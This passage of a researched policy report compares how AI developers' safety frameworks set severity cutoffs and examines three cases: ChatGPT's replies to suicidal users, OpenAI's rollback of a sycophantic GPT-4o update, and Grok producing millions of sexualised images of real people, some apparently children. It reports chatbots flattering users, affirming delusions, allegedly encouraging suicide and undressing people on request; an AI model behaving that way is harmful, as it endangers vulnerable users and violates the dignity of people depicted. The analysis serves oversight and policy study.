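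Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the numbers from California law and that they would not reduce a company's liability or the government's other powers. He added that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". The numbers' origin is a weak defence, because California never used them to limit an emergency power. Under SB 53, a limit that is too high lets a company leave a danger out of its published plan, whereas under the draft it would keep the model on sale. The claim about other powers is also hard to reconcile with the draft, which, as Stanciuc reported, bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. Cimino says export controls and national security powers would remain.

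Lowering the limit might not help much unless the test of imminence changed too. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model can guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus in about six months, but nobody is known to have started. The potential death toll is far above 50, but a judge could reasonably decide that the danger is not imminent, and would reach the same decision if the limit were 5. Developers' own capability thresholds avoid this problem because they do not depend on an attack being imminent. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for a power to block or deter models posing "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", a phrase that does not mention imminence.

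Cimino promised to revise the wording on state powers so that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a company's ability to shut down its models. He offered only to discuss the limits of 50 people and $1 billion further.

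## Wider scopes at NVIDIA, Cohere and in the EU Code of Practice

The safety frameworks of NVIDIA, a chipmaker, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, set no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. Both companies consider how likely a harm is as well as how bad it would be. The European Union's code of practice for advanced models does the same, and companies that sign it agree to report even a single death.

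### NVIDIA's score from 1 to 64

Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe NVIDIA's method, which has applied since August 2025. NVIDIA was not developing frontier models at the time, but meant to use the method on its advanced ones. Assessors score each hazard with a formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Factor | Top score | Middle | Lowest |
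|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | High probability: 4 | Medium: 3, low: 2 | Very low: 1 |
| Duration | Permanent: 2 | Intermittent: 1 | Transient: 0.5 |
| Speed of onset | Instantaneous: 2 | Rapid: 1 | Gradual or cumulative: 0.5 |
| Detectability | Latent fault: 2 | Hard to detect: 1 | Easy to detect: 0.5 |
| Predictability | Random: 2 | Uniform: 1 | Localised: 0.5 |

For example, recruitment software might often mark down applicants with foreign names (4). A rejected applicant rarely gets the job later, so the harm is permanent (2), but it builds up gradually (0.5). It is hard to detect because applicants see only their own results (1), and localised because it falls on particular groups (0.5). The score is 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 0.5) = 15.

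NVIDIA's formula has no severity cutoff, but it also doesn't measure how many people are hurt or how badly. It defines severity only by how long a harm lasts and how fast it arrives. As a result, a very unlikely AI-designed virus that could kill a million people scores at most 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, while a photo app that often deletes a random picture, instantly, permanently and without warning, scores the maximum of 64.

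The formula also compresses differences in frequency. The most frequent hazards score only four times as much as the least frequent, whereas the US military's probability levels run from under 1 in a million to at least 1 in 10. NVIDIA gives no figures for "high" or "very low", so two assessors could score the same hazard differently. Simkin and colleagues accept that a single score reveals little and say the scores are useful for comparing risks across models and types of harm, but the formula gets that comparison wrong for the virus and the photo app.

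In NVIDIA's example, the risk score for disinformation falls from 49 to 5 after engineers block toxic prompts, limit how fast people can use the model and add a hidden watermark. No combination of the published factors gives 49, and the nearest possible score is 48. For those three controls to lower the score from 48 to 5, the prompt filter would have to cut the frequency from the highest level to the lowest. The example is only a template, but it shows how much a score can depend on how well an engineer believes a filter works.

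NVIDIA uses a separate rating to determine who must approve a product. It scores a model from 1 to 5 on intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest score becomes the rating. A level 5 model, such as one with a wide variety of undefined capabilities, needs a detailed assessment and approval from an independent committee. A business unit leader must approve a level 4 model. At levels 1 and 2, engineers only have to document their test results. Text generation is level 2 and recruitment is not among the listed uses, so a program that summarises CVs might need no senior approval, however many applicants it affects. Assessors could still rate it higher, since the list is not exhaustive.

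After release, NVIDIA repeats an assessment if a hazard occurs "with high severity or frequency", so frequent small harms could prompt a new assessment even if none of them is serious.

### Cohere's focus on likely harms

Cohere (2025) rates likelihood and severity in words in its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* and gives four illustrative ratings. Cohere's *Legal Terms & Policies* page still listed the framework in 2026.

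| Harm | Business use | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising CVs for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Misusing a writing assistant | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Misusing a model that writes code | Low | High to very high |

The recruitment software therefore rates high on both scales. Cohere explains that one applicant may lose a job, and that at scale whole groups suffer. This reasoning adds up separate harms, which a single-incident rule forbids. But Cohere has no rule for combining the two ratings, so a reader cannot tell whether discrimination ranks above or below child sexual abuse material. Cohere bases the "high" likelihood of discrimination on the large body of research about it, not on a count of cases.

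Cohere has commercial reasons for this focus. Its customers include banks, healthcare companies and public services, which must already follow regulations on areas such as discrimination and data protection. These customers also control how their staff use the software, so Cohere considers deliberate misuse unlikely. It acknowledges that the same models would pose different risks in a consumer chatbot.

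Cohere's other reason is that it considers research on the likelihood of long-term risks immature and often opaque. It thinks these risks are important to consider, but bases its release decisions on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". It argues that studies of biological weapons look at access to information and neglect the other steps in an attack, and that they do not systematically compare language models with the internet.

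These criticisms of some early studies were reasonable, but developers have since partly answered them. Anthropic's test for existing weapons compares people using a model with people using the online resources of 2023. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Weak evidence about a catastrophe also doesn't justify assuming that it is improbable. Hazard C, which kills a million people, outranks hazard B at any annual chance above 1 in 5,000, and no study of AI is precise enough to exclude a chance that small.

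Cohere's argument about its customers is better. An insurance clerk who uses a model to summarise CVs is unlikely to be planning a biological attack, so a company with limited staff should probably spend more of their time on the harms that CV summaries can cause. The argument holds only as long as the models are used only by that sort of customer.

Before releasing a model, Cohere checks that it shows "no significant regressions" from earlier models, and its chief scientist has the final say. This rule can let a frequent harm continue indefinitely. If the old model unfairly marked down 3% of foreign applicants and the new one does the same, the new one passes, even if ten times as many employers now use it. A new danger could also pass, because a model that has become better at designing viruses has not regressed on any performance test. Cohere would notice this ability only if one of its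 safety tests measured it.

### What counts as systemic risk in the EU

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's limit. The experts who drafted the chapter assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

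The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. An appendix to the *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, lists three further conditions for a risk to be systemic. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. The word "significant" is a severity cutoff, but the appendix doesn't set a minimum number of deaths or require the harm to come from a single incident. It also treats a model's number of users as a possible source of risk, so a small harm can matter more when it reaches more people.

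Companies that sign the Code first list possible risks, and they must draw on examples that include discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. They then keep the risks they judge to be systemic. Four always stay on the list: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

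For each remaining risk, the company estimates probability and severity. It may use figures, such as a percentage range and a range of damage in euros, or only words, such as "unlikely" and "high". It must also define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do. For risks outside the four, it can use other criteria if tiers do not suit them. It may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. The company writes its own test of acceptable risk but must justify it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body.

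The condition about advanced capabilities probably excludes many of the frequent harms on the long list. A weaker chatbot could also tell people to mix bleach with another cleaning product, so that risk is not specific to the most advanced models. The same is true of bias against foreign names. The chapter's chairs want the Commission to apply the duties only to risks that are specific to the frontier, because they fear that the computing limit will soon cover hundreds of models, most of them far from the most advanced. Narrowing the duties this way would keep the rules manageable, but a company could then leave a deadly mistake out of its risk assessment because older models made it too.

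### Reporting a single death

The Code's rules on serious incidents cover much smaller harms. A company must send the AI Office a first report within a set number of days of learning, or having good reason to suspect, that its model was involved in such an incident.

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
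| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The model's part in the incident may be indirect. Companies must look for incidents in their own data and in police reports, news coverage and social media. They must also give users a way to report incidents. A company's report must cover the cause, the company's response and any related patterns, which can include data on near misses. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

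Under these rules, hazard B, which causes 200 separate deaths a year, would produce about five reportable deaths every ten days. The company could put similar deaths from the same period into one report. It would then have to investigate the deaths and take them into account in its next risk assessment. Google DeepMind's framework lacks this feedback for accidents outside its chosen areas. But a reported death does not automatically count as a systemic risk. The company could investigate, conclude that older models give the same bad advice, and keep selling the model without breaking its promise to release only models with acceptable systemic risk.

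The Code therefore treats the same harm differently before and after release.

| Frequent harm | Likely to count as a systemic risk? | Reportable afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal advice about cleaning products | Probably not | Yes, after one death |
| Recruitment software that marks down foreign names | Probably not | Yes, if it breaches EU law on fundamental rights |
| A cloned voice that swindles someone out of $40,000 | Probably not | Only if the loss is "serious harm to property" |
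| A wrong answer that costs someone a day's work | No | No |

Even reportable harms go unreported if nobody connects them to a model or if the model is too small for the rules to apply. The US military would rate even a lost day's work as "marginal".

### How the twelve frameworks compare

Most developers cover far fewer risks than the Code lists. METR compared the twelve published frameworks in December 2025 and found discrimination only in Cohere's and NVIDIA's, and child sexual exploitation only in Cohere's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that nine of the twelve monitor only two to four areas, usually drawn from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Meta is a partial exception because its list of catastrophic outcomes includes widespread economic damage from large-scale scams, so many small thefts count as one large harm.

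Outside experts have also narrowed their focus. Bengio and colleagues covered bias and privacy in their 2025 report but dropped both in 2026 to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier. They left the broader concerns to other bodies, such as a United Nations panel.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored each company against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Cohere and NVIDIA did not score well, despite their wider scopes.

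| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% |
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% |

Cohere nevertheless scored highest of all twelve on one criterion, with 75% for prioritising the most severe and probable risks. It lost marks elsewhere partly because the assessors judged coverage against four areas, none of which is discrimination. They penalised Cohere for omitting weapons and apparently gave it no credit for including biased hiring. It also scored 0% on how it tests models for dangerous capabilities.

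The scoring criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which recommends that companies state the risk they will tolerate as probability times severity per unit of time, such as less than a 1% chance of $100 million in damage per year. A yearly limit like this could cover the combined damage from 3,000 separate thefts, unless the company also required the damage to come from a single incident. None of the twelve companies has set such a limit.

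The table is a poor guide to which company's products do the least harm, because the scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks rather than how they behave. A company with careful engineers and a vague policy would score badly. The assessors also used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

### Whether a wider scope changes a release

There appears to be no public record of NVIDIA or Cohere delaying, restricting or cancelling a model because of discrimination or any other frequent harm, or of any company doing so under the EU Code. The clearest known example of safety testing changing a release involves a severe danger. In 2025, several companies added safeguards because of the risk of biological weapons.

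One reason may be that the broad frameworks are weak on this point. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks, but not in Cohere's or NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's framework provides for pausing development "when necessary" and gives risk teams authority to intervene in product launches. But it sets no score that requires either step, so a product with a hazard scored at 64 could still go on sale with the right approval.

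The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that a wider scope makes no difference. Cohere says it investigates and fixes any regression before release, and outsiders would probably never hear about a model that was delayed because it had become more biased. Decisions under the EU Code are also mostly hidden. Companies must explain to the AI Office why they judged a model safe enough to release, but they only have to publish a summary, and only if doing so helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

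## ChatGPT conversations about suicide

ChatGPT presents a real hazard similar to the hypothetical Hazard B, which kills 200 people a year one at a time. Some users tell ChatGPT that they are thinking of suicide, and a bad answer could put a life at risk. Each death would be a separate event, far too small to meet the cutoffs in OpenAI's frameworks. But because ChatGPT has about a billion users, even a very small chance of a fatal answer could lead to many deaths a year.

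### How many users show signs of distress

The best figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the share of users who show signs of distress in a given week. Platformer, a technology newsletter, multiplied those shares by the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. The number of users has grown since. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) put weekly users of all OpenAI's products at more than one billion in September, and Sacra, a research firm, reports that an OpenAI product lead put ChatGPT alone at 1.2 billion in November.

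| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

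The last column assumes that the shares have not changed since October 2025. One person can show several of these signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once.

To measure these shares, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation, asked outside clinicians to review the descriptions, and looked for matching conversations in ChatGPT's traffic. The conversations are hard to measure because they are so rare. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

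Suppose that 100 out of every 100,000 users are planning suicide, and a detection system finds 80 of them but wrongly flags 70 other users. It classifies more than 99.9% of users correctly, but the estimated share is 0.15% when the true share is 0.1%, and nearly half of the flagged users are not planning suicide. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. It gives no margin of error, doesn't explain whether it corrected the shares for false alarms, and warns that the shares "may change materially" as its methods improve.

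The figure for suicide could also be too low, because it includes only users who give explicit signs and leaves out those who only hint. OpenAI separately estimated that 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

OpenAI does not appear to have updated any of these shares by early December 2026. On 30 October it promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The report will address violence prevention and "other community safety issues", which could include suicide. The first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company has not listed the measurements it will include.

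The announcement was mostly about danger to other people. OpenAI disclosed more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in three months but gave no earlier figure for comparison. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone else. OpenAI's position in September 2025 was that, for privacy reasons, it did not contact the police about users who might harm themselves, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

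### How many deaths would reach a cutoff

In 2025, 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning. We can calculate what fraction of them would have to die because of ChatGPT for the deaths in a year to reach each cutoff. California's limit is about 50 deaths, and the looser reading of OpenAI's "thousands" is 1,000. We count a death only if the person would have lived without the chatbot.

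The share of people that 50 deaths would represent depends on how many different people have these conversations over a year. If the same 1.2 million people have them every week, 50 deaths would be 1 in 24,000. If 1.2 million new people have them each week, the yearly total is 62.4 million, and 50 deaths would be about 1 in 1.2 million. The actual share must be between these two figures.

| Deaths a year because of ChatGPT | If the same people return every week | If the people are different every week |
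|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 62,000 |

With 1.2 billion users and the same shares, each of these fractions would be a third smaller. Nobody knows the true fraction, which could be zero or higher than any number in the table. The calculation shows only that a yearly total of 50 deaths would not require ChatGPT to be dangerous to the typical user in distress, or even to one in a thousand of them. Under California's law, the 50 deaths would not qualify because they would not come from a single incident.

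National statistics are unlikely to show whether ChatGPT causes or prevents suicides. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users in 2025 would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. Another 1,000 deaths would raise that number by 1.4%, which could easily be hidden by normal year-to-year variation. If ChatGPT prevented 1,000 suicides a year, the change would be just as hard to detect.

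Suicidal thoughts are also common among people who have never used a chatbot. Platformer cites a National Alliance on Mental Illness finding that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Some ChatGPT users can therefore be expected to have such thoughts, and OpenAI's 0.15% figure is not evidence that the chatbot caused them.

### The lawsuits

Most of the public evidence that ChatGPT has contributed to deaths comes from lawsuits and press reports. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI after he killed himself. The same week, Axios notes, The Wall Street Journal reported that a 56-year-old man had killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. In another case, a 29-year-old woman asked ChatGPT to help with her suicide note. ChatGPT did not encourage her to die, but it also did not alert anyone, which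 a human therapist would have had to do.

More suits followed. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in a US court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who survived the attempt and alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. In October the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

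A California court has combined many of these cases into a single proceeding. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* reported this in February 2026, after the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court to expect more cases. OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment because first filings often leave out facts that emerge later. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, one of the most recent reports, describes families who are still finding out whether they can hold the company legally responsible. No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

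On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general, including those of Arizona and West Virginia, also announced suits accusing OpenAI of various illegal practices. Many of the claims are similar to ones that Meta had settled in August. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one investigation than to eight separate findings against the company.

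These cases are more informative than most arguments about technology and suicide because a court can read what the chatbot wrote in the days before a death. The logs cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot. The man with bipolar disorder, for instance, might have had a manic episode anyway. A jury can still decide whether the chatbot was a substantial factor in one death, and a series of verdicts finding that it was would establish a minimum number of such deaths per year. The verdicts would not give a rate, because some families never see the conversations and others choose not to sue.

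### How ChatGPT answers people at risk

The chatbot's answers can be tested without waiting for a death. OpenAI collected more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide and graded the replies automatically. The October 2025 GPT-5 model gave an acceptable reply in 91% of them, up from 77% for the version released in August. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

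However, any two of the clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply only 71% to 77% of the time, so the verdict on about a quarter of the replies depends on which clinician gives it.

The 9% failure rate comes from conversations that OpenAI chose because its models found them hard, so it can't be applied to suicidal users in general. For real conversations, OpenAI estimates that unsatisfactory replies became 65% less common, but it has not published the rate before or after. Even if ChatGPT gave a bad reply to only 1 in 100 of the 1.2 million people a week, that would be 12,000 people every week.

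In October 2026, however, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers posed as teenagers and tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to direct the user to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it.

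The testers also linked more than a dozen new accounts to parents and openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders, but no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of such conversations, which suggests that the system responds to a long history and may miss a child whose first message is serious. The Institute gets some funding from companies whose products it assesses, though it says they have no influence over its results.

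Both sets of tests measure the quality of replies, not what happened to the people who received them. A teenager may already know the helpline number that a reply leaves out, or may never call the number that a reply provides. Still, OpenAI can count and correct poor replies within weeks, whereas proving in court that a reply contributed to a death may take years.

### Evidence that chatbots help

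Some users probably benefit. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* quotes Jason Nagata, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, who believes that AI can "broaden access to mental health support" but warns about its limitations. This is an expert's opinion rather than a measurement, but it is plausible because a chatbot is available at any hour, costs little or nothing, and can be easier to confide in than a parent.

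In a 2024 survey by researchers at Stanford, about 3% of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and could not include anyone who had died. In a 2025 randomised trial at Dartmouth, adults who used a chatbot built for therapy had a larger fall in depression symptoms than those on a waiting list. Because that chatbot was specialised and closely supervised, the result may not apply to general-purpose chatbots.

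ChatGPT could therefore either reduce or increase the total number of suicides. Even if it reduced the total, the deaths it causes would not be acceptable if OpenAI could avoid them. A medicine that saves 3,000 patients a year and kills 200 is worth having, but its maker still has to investigate the 200 deaths.

### Why the Preparedness Framework leaves suicide out

OpenAI has not explained why suicide is missing from its *Preparedness Framework*, but its five criteria for a tracked risk make the omission easy to understand. The harm is irremediable, though, and judging by the chat logs, the pathway to it seems plausible. It could also count as severe if OpenAI added up separate deaths.

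This harm fits the other two criteria less well. People died by suicide long before 2021, so the outcome is net new only if chatbots cause it on a new scale. Like wrong dosing advice, the harm also fails the measurability criterion, because it comes from bad answers rather than greater ability. The October 2025 model, which was better at recognising distress, was presumably safer than the one it replaced.

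Persuasion was the closest category to conversations about suicide that OpenAI tracked, and OpenAI dropped it four months before the parents of the 16-year-old sued. Keeping it would probably have made little difference, because the persuasion tests did not examine how a model responds to a lonely teenager after weeks of conversation.

### OpenAI's other safeguards

OpenAI handles suicide through several other policies and product features, including usage policies that prohibit promoting suicide or self-harm. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says the company enforces such rules partly with automated filters and human reviewers. These rules work against someone who sets out to hurt others, but a person who confides that they want to die has not broken any rule, and closing their account would not make them safer.

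OpenAI's rules for the model's own behaviour, set out in a document called the Model Spec, are more useful here. Since October 2025 the Model Spec has stated more explicitly that a model should support people's real relationships, avoid affirming delusions and watch for indirect signs of suicide risk. OpenAI published another update on 29 October 2026.

Other features are meant to detect danger and bring in a human. ChatGPT declines to give instructions for suicide and shows local crisis services instead, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*. An adult user can name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user seems to need support. OpenAI has also added safety summaries, with advice from clinicians, so that the model can take warning signs from earlier conversations into account.

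Parents have been able to link their accounts to their children's since September 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* describes a system that automatically puts anyone OpenAI estimates to be under 18 into the teen mode. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that the system did not switch its test accounts with an adult's date of birth to the teen mode, even after testers told the chatbot they were 13.

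OpenAI runs baseline safety tests before releasing a model. These have long covered suicide and self-harm, and in October 2025 it added tests for emotional reliance and for other mental health emergencies. It publishes results in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes one of the new tests, which checks whether a model produces prohibited content when a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

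Of all these measures, only the baseline tests give OpenAI a natural opportunity to stop a model before it reaches the public.

| Measure | When it applies | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policies | During use | No |
| Model Spec | During training and use | Not by itself, since OpenAI sets no minimum level of compliance |
| Baseline safety tests | Before release | Only if OpenAI decides to act on a bad result |
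| System cards | At release | No, they report results |
| Parental controls and trusted contacts | During use | No |
| California's companion chatbot law | From the start of the service | Indirectly, because an operator must have a crisis procedure |
| EU rules on reporting deaths | After a death | No |

OpenAI has not published a minimum score that a model must reach on the baseline tests before release. By contrast, its Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards before release once a model crosses the threshold for biological weapons. A company could reasonably decline to require a perfect score on tests it made difficult on purpose, but it could still set a minimum or promise to explain publicly why it released a model that scored worse than the last one.

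### The withdrawal of a flattering model

OpenAI has withdrawn a model over a much smaller harm than a death. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon noticed that the chatbot had become excessively flattering, and posted conversations in which it praised ridiculous business ideas and supported someone's decision to stop taking medication. On 28 April OpenAI began to restore the previous version.

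OpenAI explained what went wrong in a 2 May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. One cause was a training change that gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreement over good advice. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway.

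OpenAI went back to the old version without waiting for an estimate of casualties. It acted because the behaviour was obviously bad and could affect hundreds of millions of people, and it named mental health and emotional over-reliance among its concerns. The decision was also fairly easy, since the old version was ready to use and going back to it meant some embarrassment and a few days' work. Holding back a major new model for months because of its replies to suicidal users would be a much bigger setback for the company, and there is no public example of OpenAI doing so.

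In the same post, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and even if users liked the model. This is the closest OpenAI has come to letting harms below the cutoff block a release the way biological weapons risks can. OpenAI did not say how severe these problems must be to block a launch, so it decides case by case.

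## Sexualised images made with Grok

Enough deaths among suicidal ChatGPT users would add up to a cutoff, but the sexualised pictures that people made with Grok in early 2026 never would, because a fake picture of a woman in her underwear normally causes no deaths or property damage. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and it also works inside Musk's social network, X. From late December 2025, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and tell it in a few words to undress the person or change their pose, and Grok posted the results on X.

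### How many images Grok made

The largest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It randomly sampled 20,000 images that Grok produced between 29 December, when the editing feature launched, and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH used AI to help classify the sample and found 12,995 sexualised images, or 65%. Grok made about 4.6 million images in those 11 days, so CCDH estimated that about 3 million were sexualised. In the sample, 101 sexualised images appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,300, or an average of one every 41 seconds.

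The figures are consistent with each other if the unrounded total was about 4.62 million images. A random sample of 20,000 is large enough to put the 65% within a percentage point of the true share, provided the images were classified correctly. The figure for children is less certain because it depends on only 101 images. Sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. The estimate of 23,000 is near the middle of that range, although *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) presents it as a minimum ("at least" 23,000).

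The New York Times (2026) used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model detected women and the other classified images as sexual or not, and people then checked a selection. The newspaper's estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women must also be an extrapolation, because it is more than three times the number of images analysed. Euronews (2026) gives a lower hourly rate.

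| Estimate | People shown | Period | Sexualised images | Images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Men, women and children | 11 days | 3 million | 11,400 |
| The New York Times | Women | 9 days | At least 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| Euronews | Adults and children | Early January | No total | 6,700 |

None of these figures measures the number of victims. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, and did not determine whether anyone had consented. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves, and one celebrity could appear in thousands of images. Even if only 1 in 100 of the 3 million images showed a real person who had not consented, that would be 30,000 images in 11 days.

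Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes a user who turned a child's "before-school selfie" into a picture of her in a bikini. The post was still on X on 15 January, as were 28 of the other 100 images of children in the sample. After X removed a post, anyone with the direct URL could still open the image.

### The cutoff in xAI's framework

When the feature launched, xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, dated 20 August 2025, focused on requests that could lead to over 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage through cyberterrorism or weapons of mass destruction (xAI, 2025). A day after the launch, xAI replaced it with a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* that used California's definition, with its limits of 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident (xAI, 2025).

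In both versions, these figures set a priority, not a strict limit. xAI also had a "basic refusal policy", under which its models should decline requests that show "clear intent to engage in criminal activity which poses risks of severe harm". A request to undress a child would seem to qualify, so xAI could have treated at least some of these images as a failure under its own framework.

However, xAI set no test for such failures. To meet its two numerical conditions for release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and be dishonest in fewer than half the cases in an honesty test. The framework's extra filters were for weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism.

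A similar limit of 1 failure in 20 requests would have been too loose for sexualised images. If users had made 3 million requests and Grok had refused 95% of them, it would still have produced 150,000 images. A limit on the failure rate works better for nerve agents, because few people ask for help making them.

xAI had also presented X as an early warning system, writing that it monitored Grok's public conversations there and responded rapidly to risks. The images appeared in exactly that place. Vergnolle cites press reports of internal documents showing that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

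The current framework took effect on 30 June 2026 and contains no figure for deaths or damage. xAI (2026) now lists four main areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It includes fundamental rights among the interests that a severe risk could harm, and xAI plans to estimate both probability and severity. The refusal policy now covers criminal requests in general, not only those involving severe harm. xAI may also reassess a model after a serious incident, or if adding the model to another xAI product materially increases the risk.

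These changes would make it easier for xAI to assess a similar feature before launch, but they do not require it to. Six months after the episode, the new framework did not mention sexual images, whereas Cohere's framework had named child sexual abuse material since 2025.

### Three million times zero

A scale of deaths and dollars puts the harm from each image, and therefore from all three million, at zero. Hazard B, which causes 200 separate deaths a year, would count if a company dropped the single-incident rule and set a low enough yearly limit, but neither change would make the images count. If one victim killed herself, the scale would include her death but still put the harm to everyone else at zero.

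California's definition also covers serious injuries, and a court might treat severe trauma as one. The images would still fall outside the definition, because users directed Grok and making sexual images is not among the crimes it lists.

The US military's matrix at least covers the harm. If a victim is too anxious to go to work for a day, the injury is marginal, and a frequent marginal hazard is a serious risk. If she goes to work anyway, the injury is negligible and the risk is medium. NVIDIA's formula gives 16 points to a harm that is frequent, permanent, instantaneous, easy to detect and concentrated on one group. A very unlikely virus that could kill a million people can score no more than that, so the formula counts the harm but doesn't show how large it is.

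A better way to compare distress with death is to count quality-adjusted life years, as health economists do. A year of full health is worth 1, and a year at 90% of full health is worth 0.9. If 100,000 people found such pictures of themselves and each lost a tenth of their quality of life for a month, the total loss would be about 830 years. That is equivalent to about 17 deaths, if each death takes 50 years from a young adult. If the distress lasted a year, the loss would be equivalent to 200 deaths, four times California's limit. Nobody seems to have measured how long the distress lasted for the people in Grok's images.

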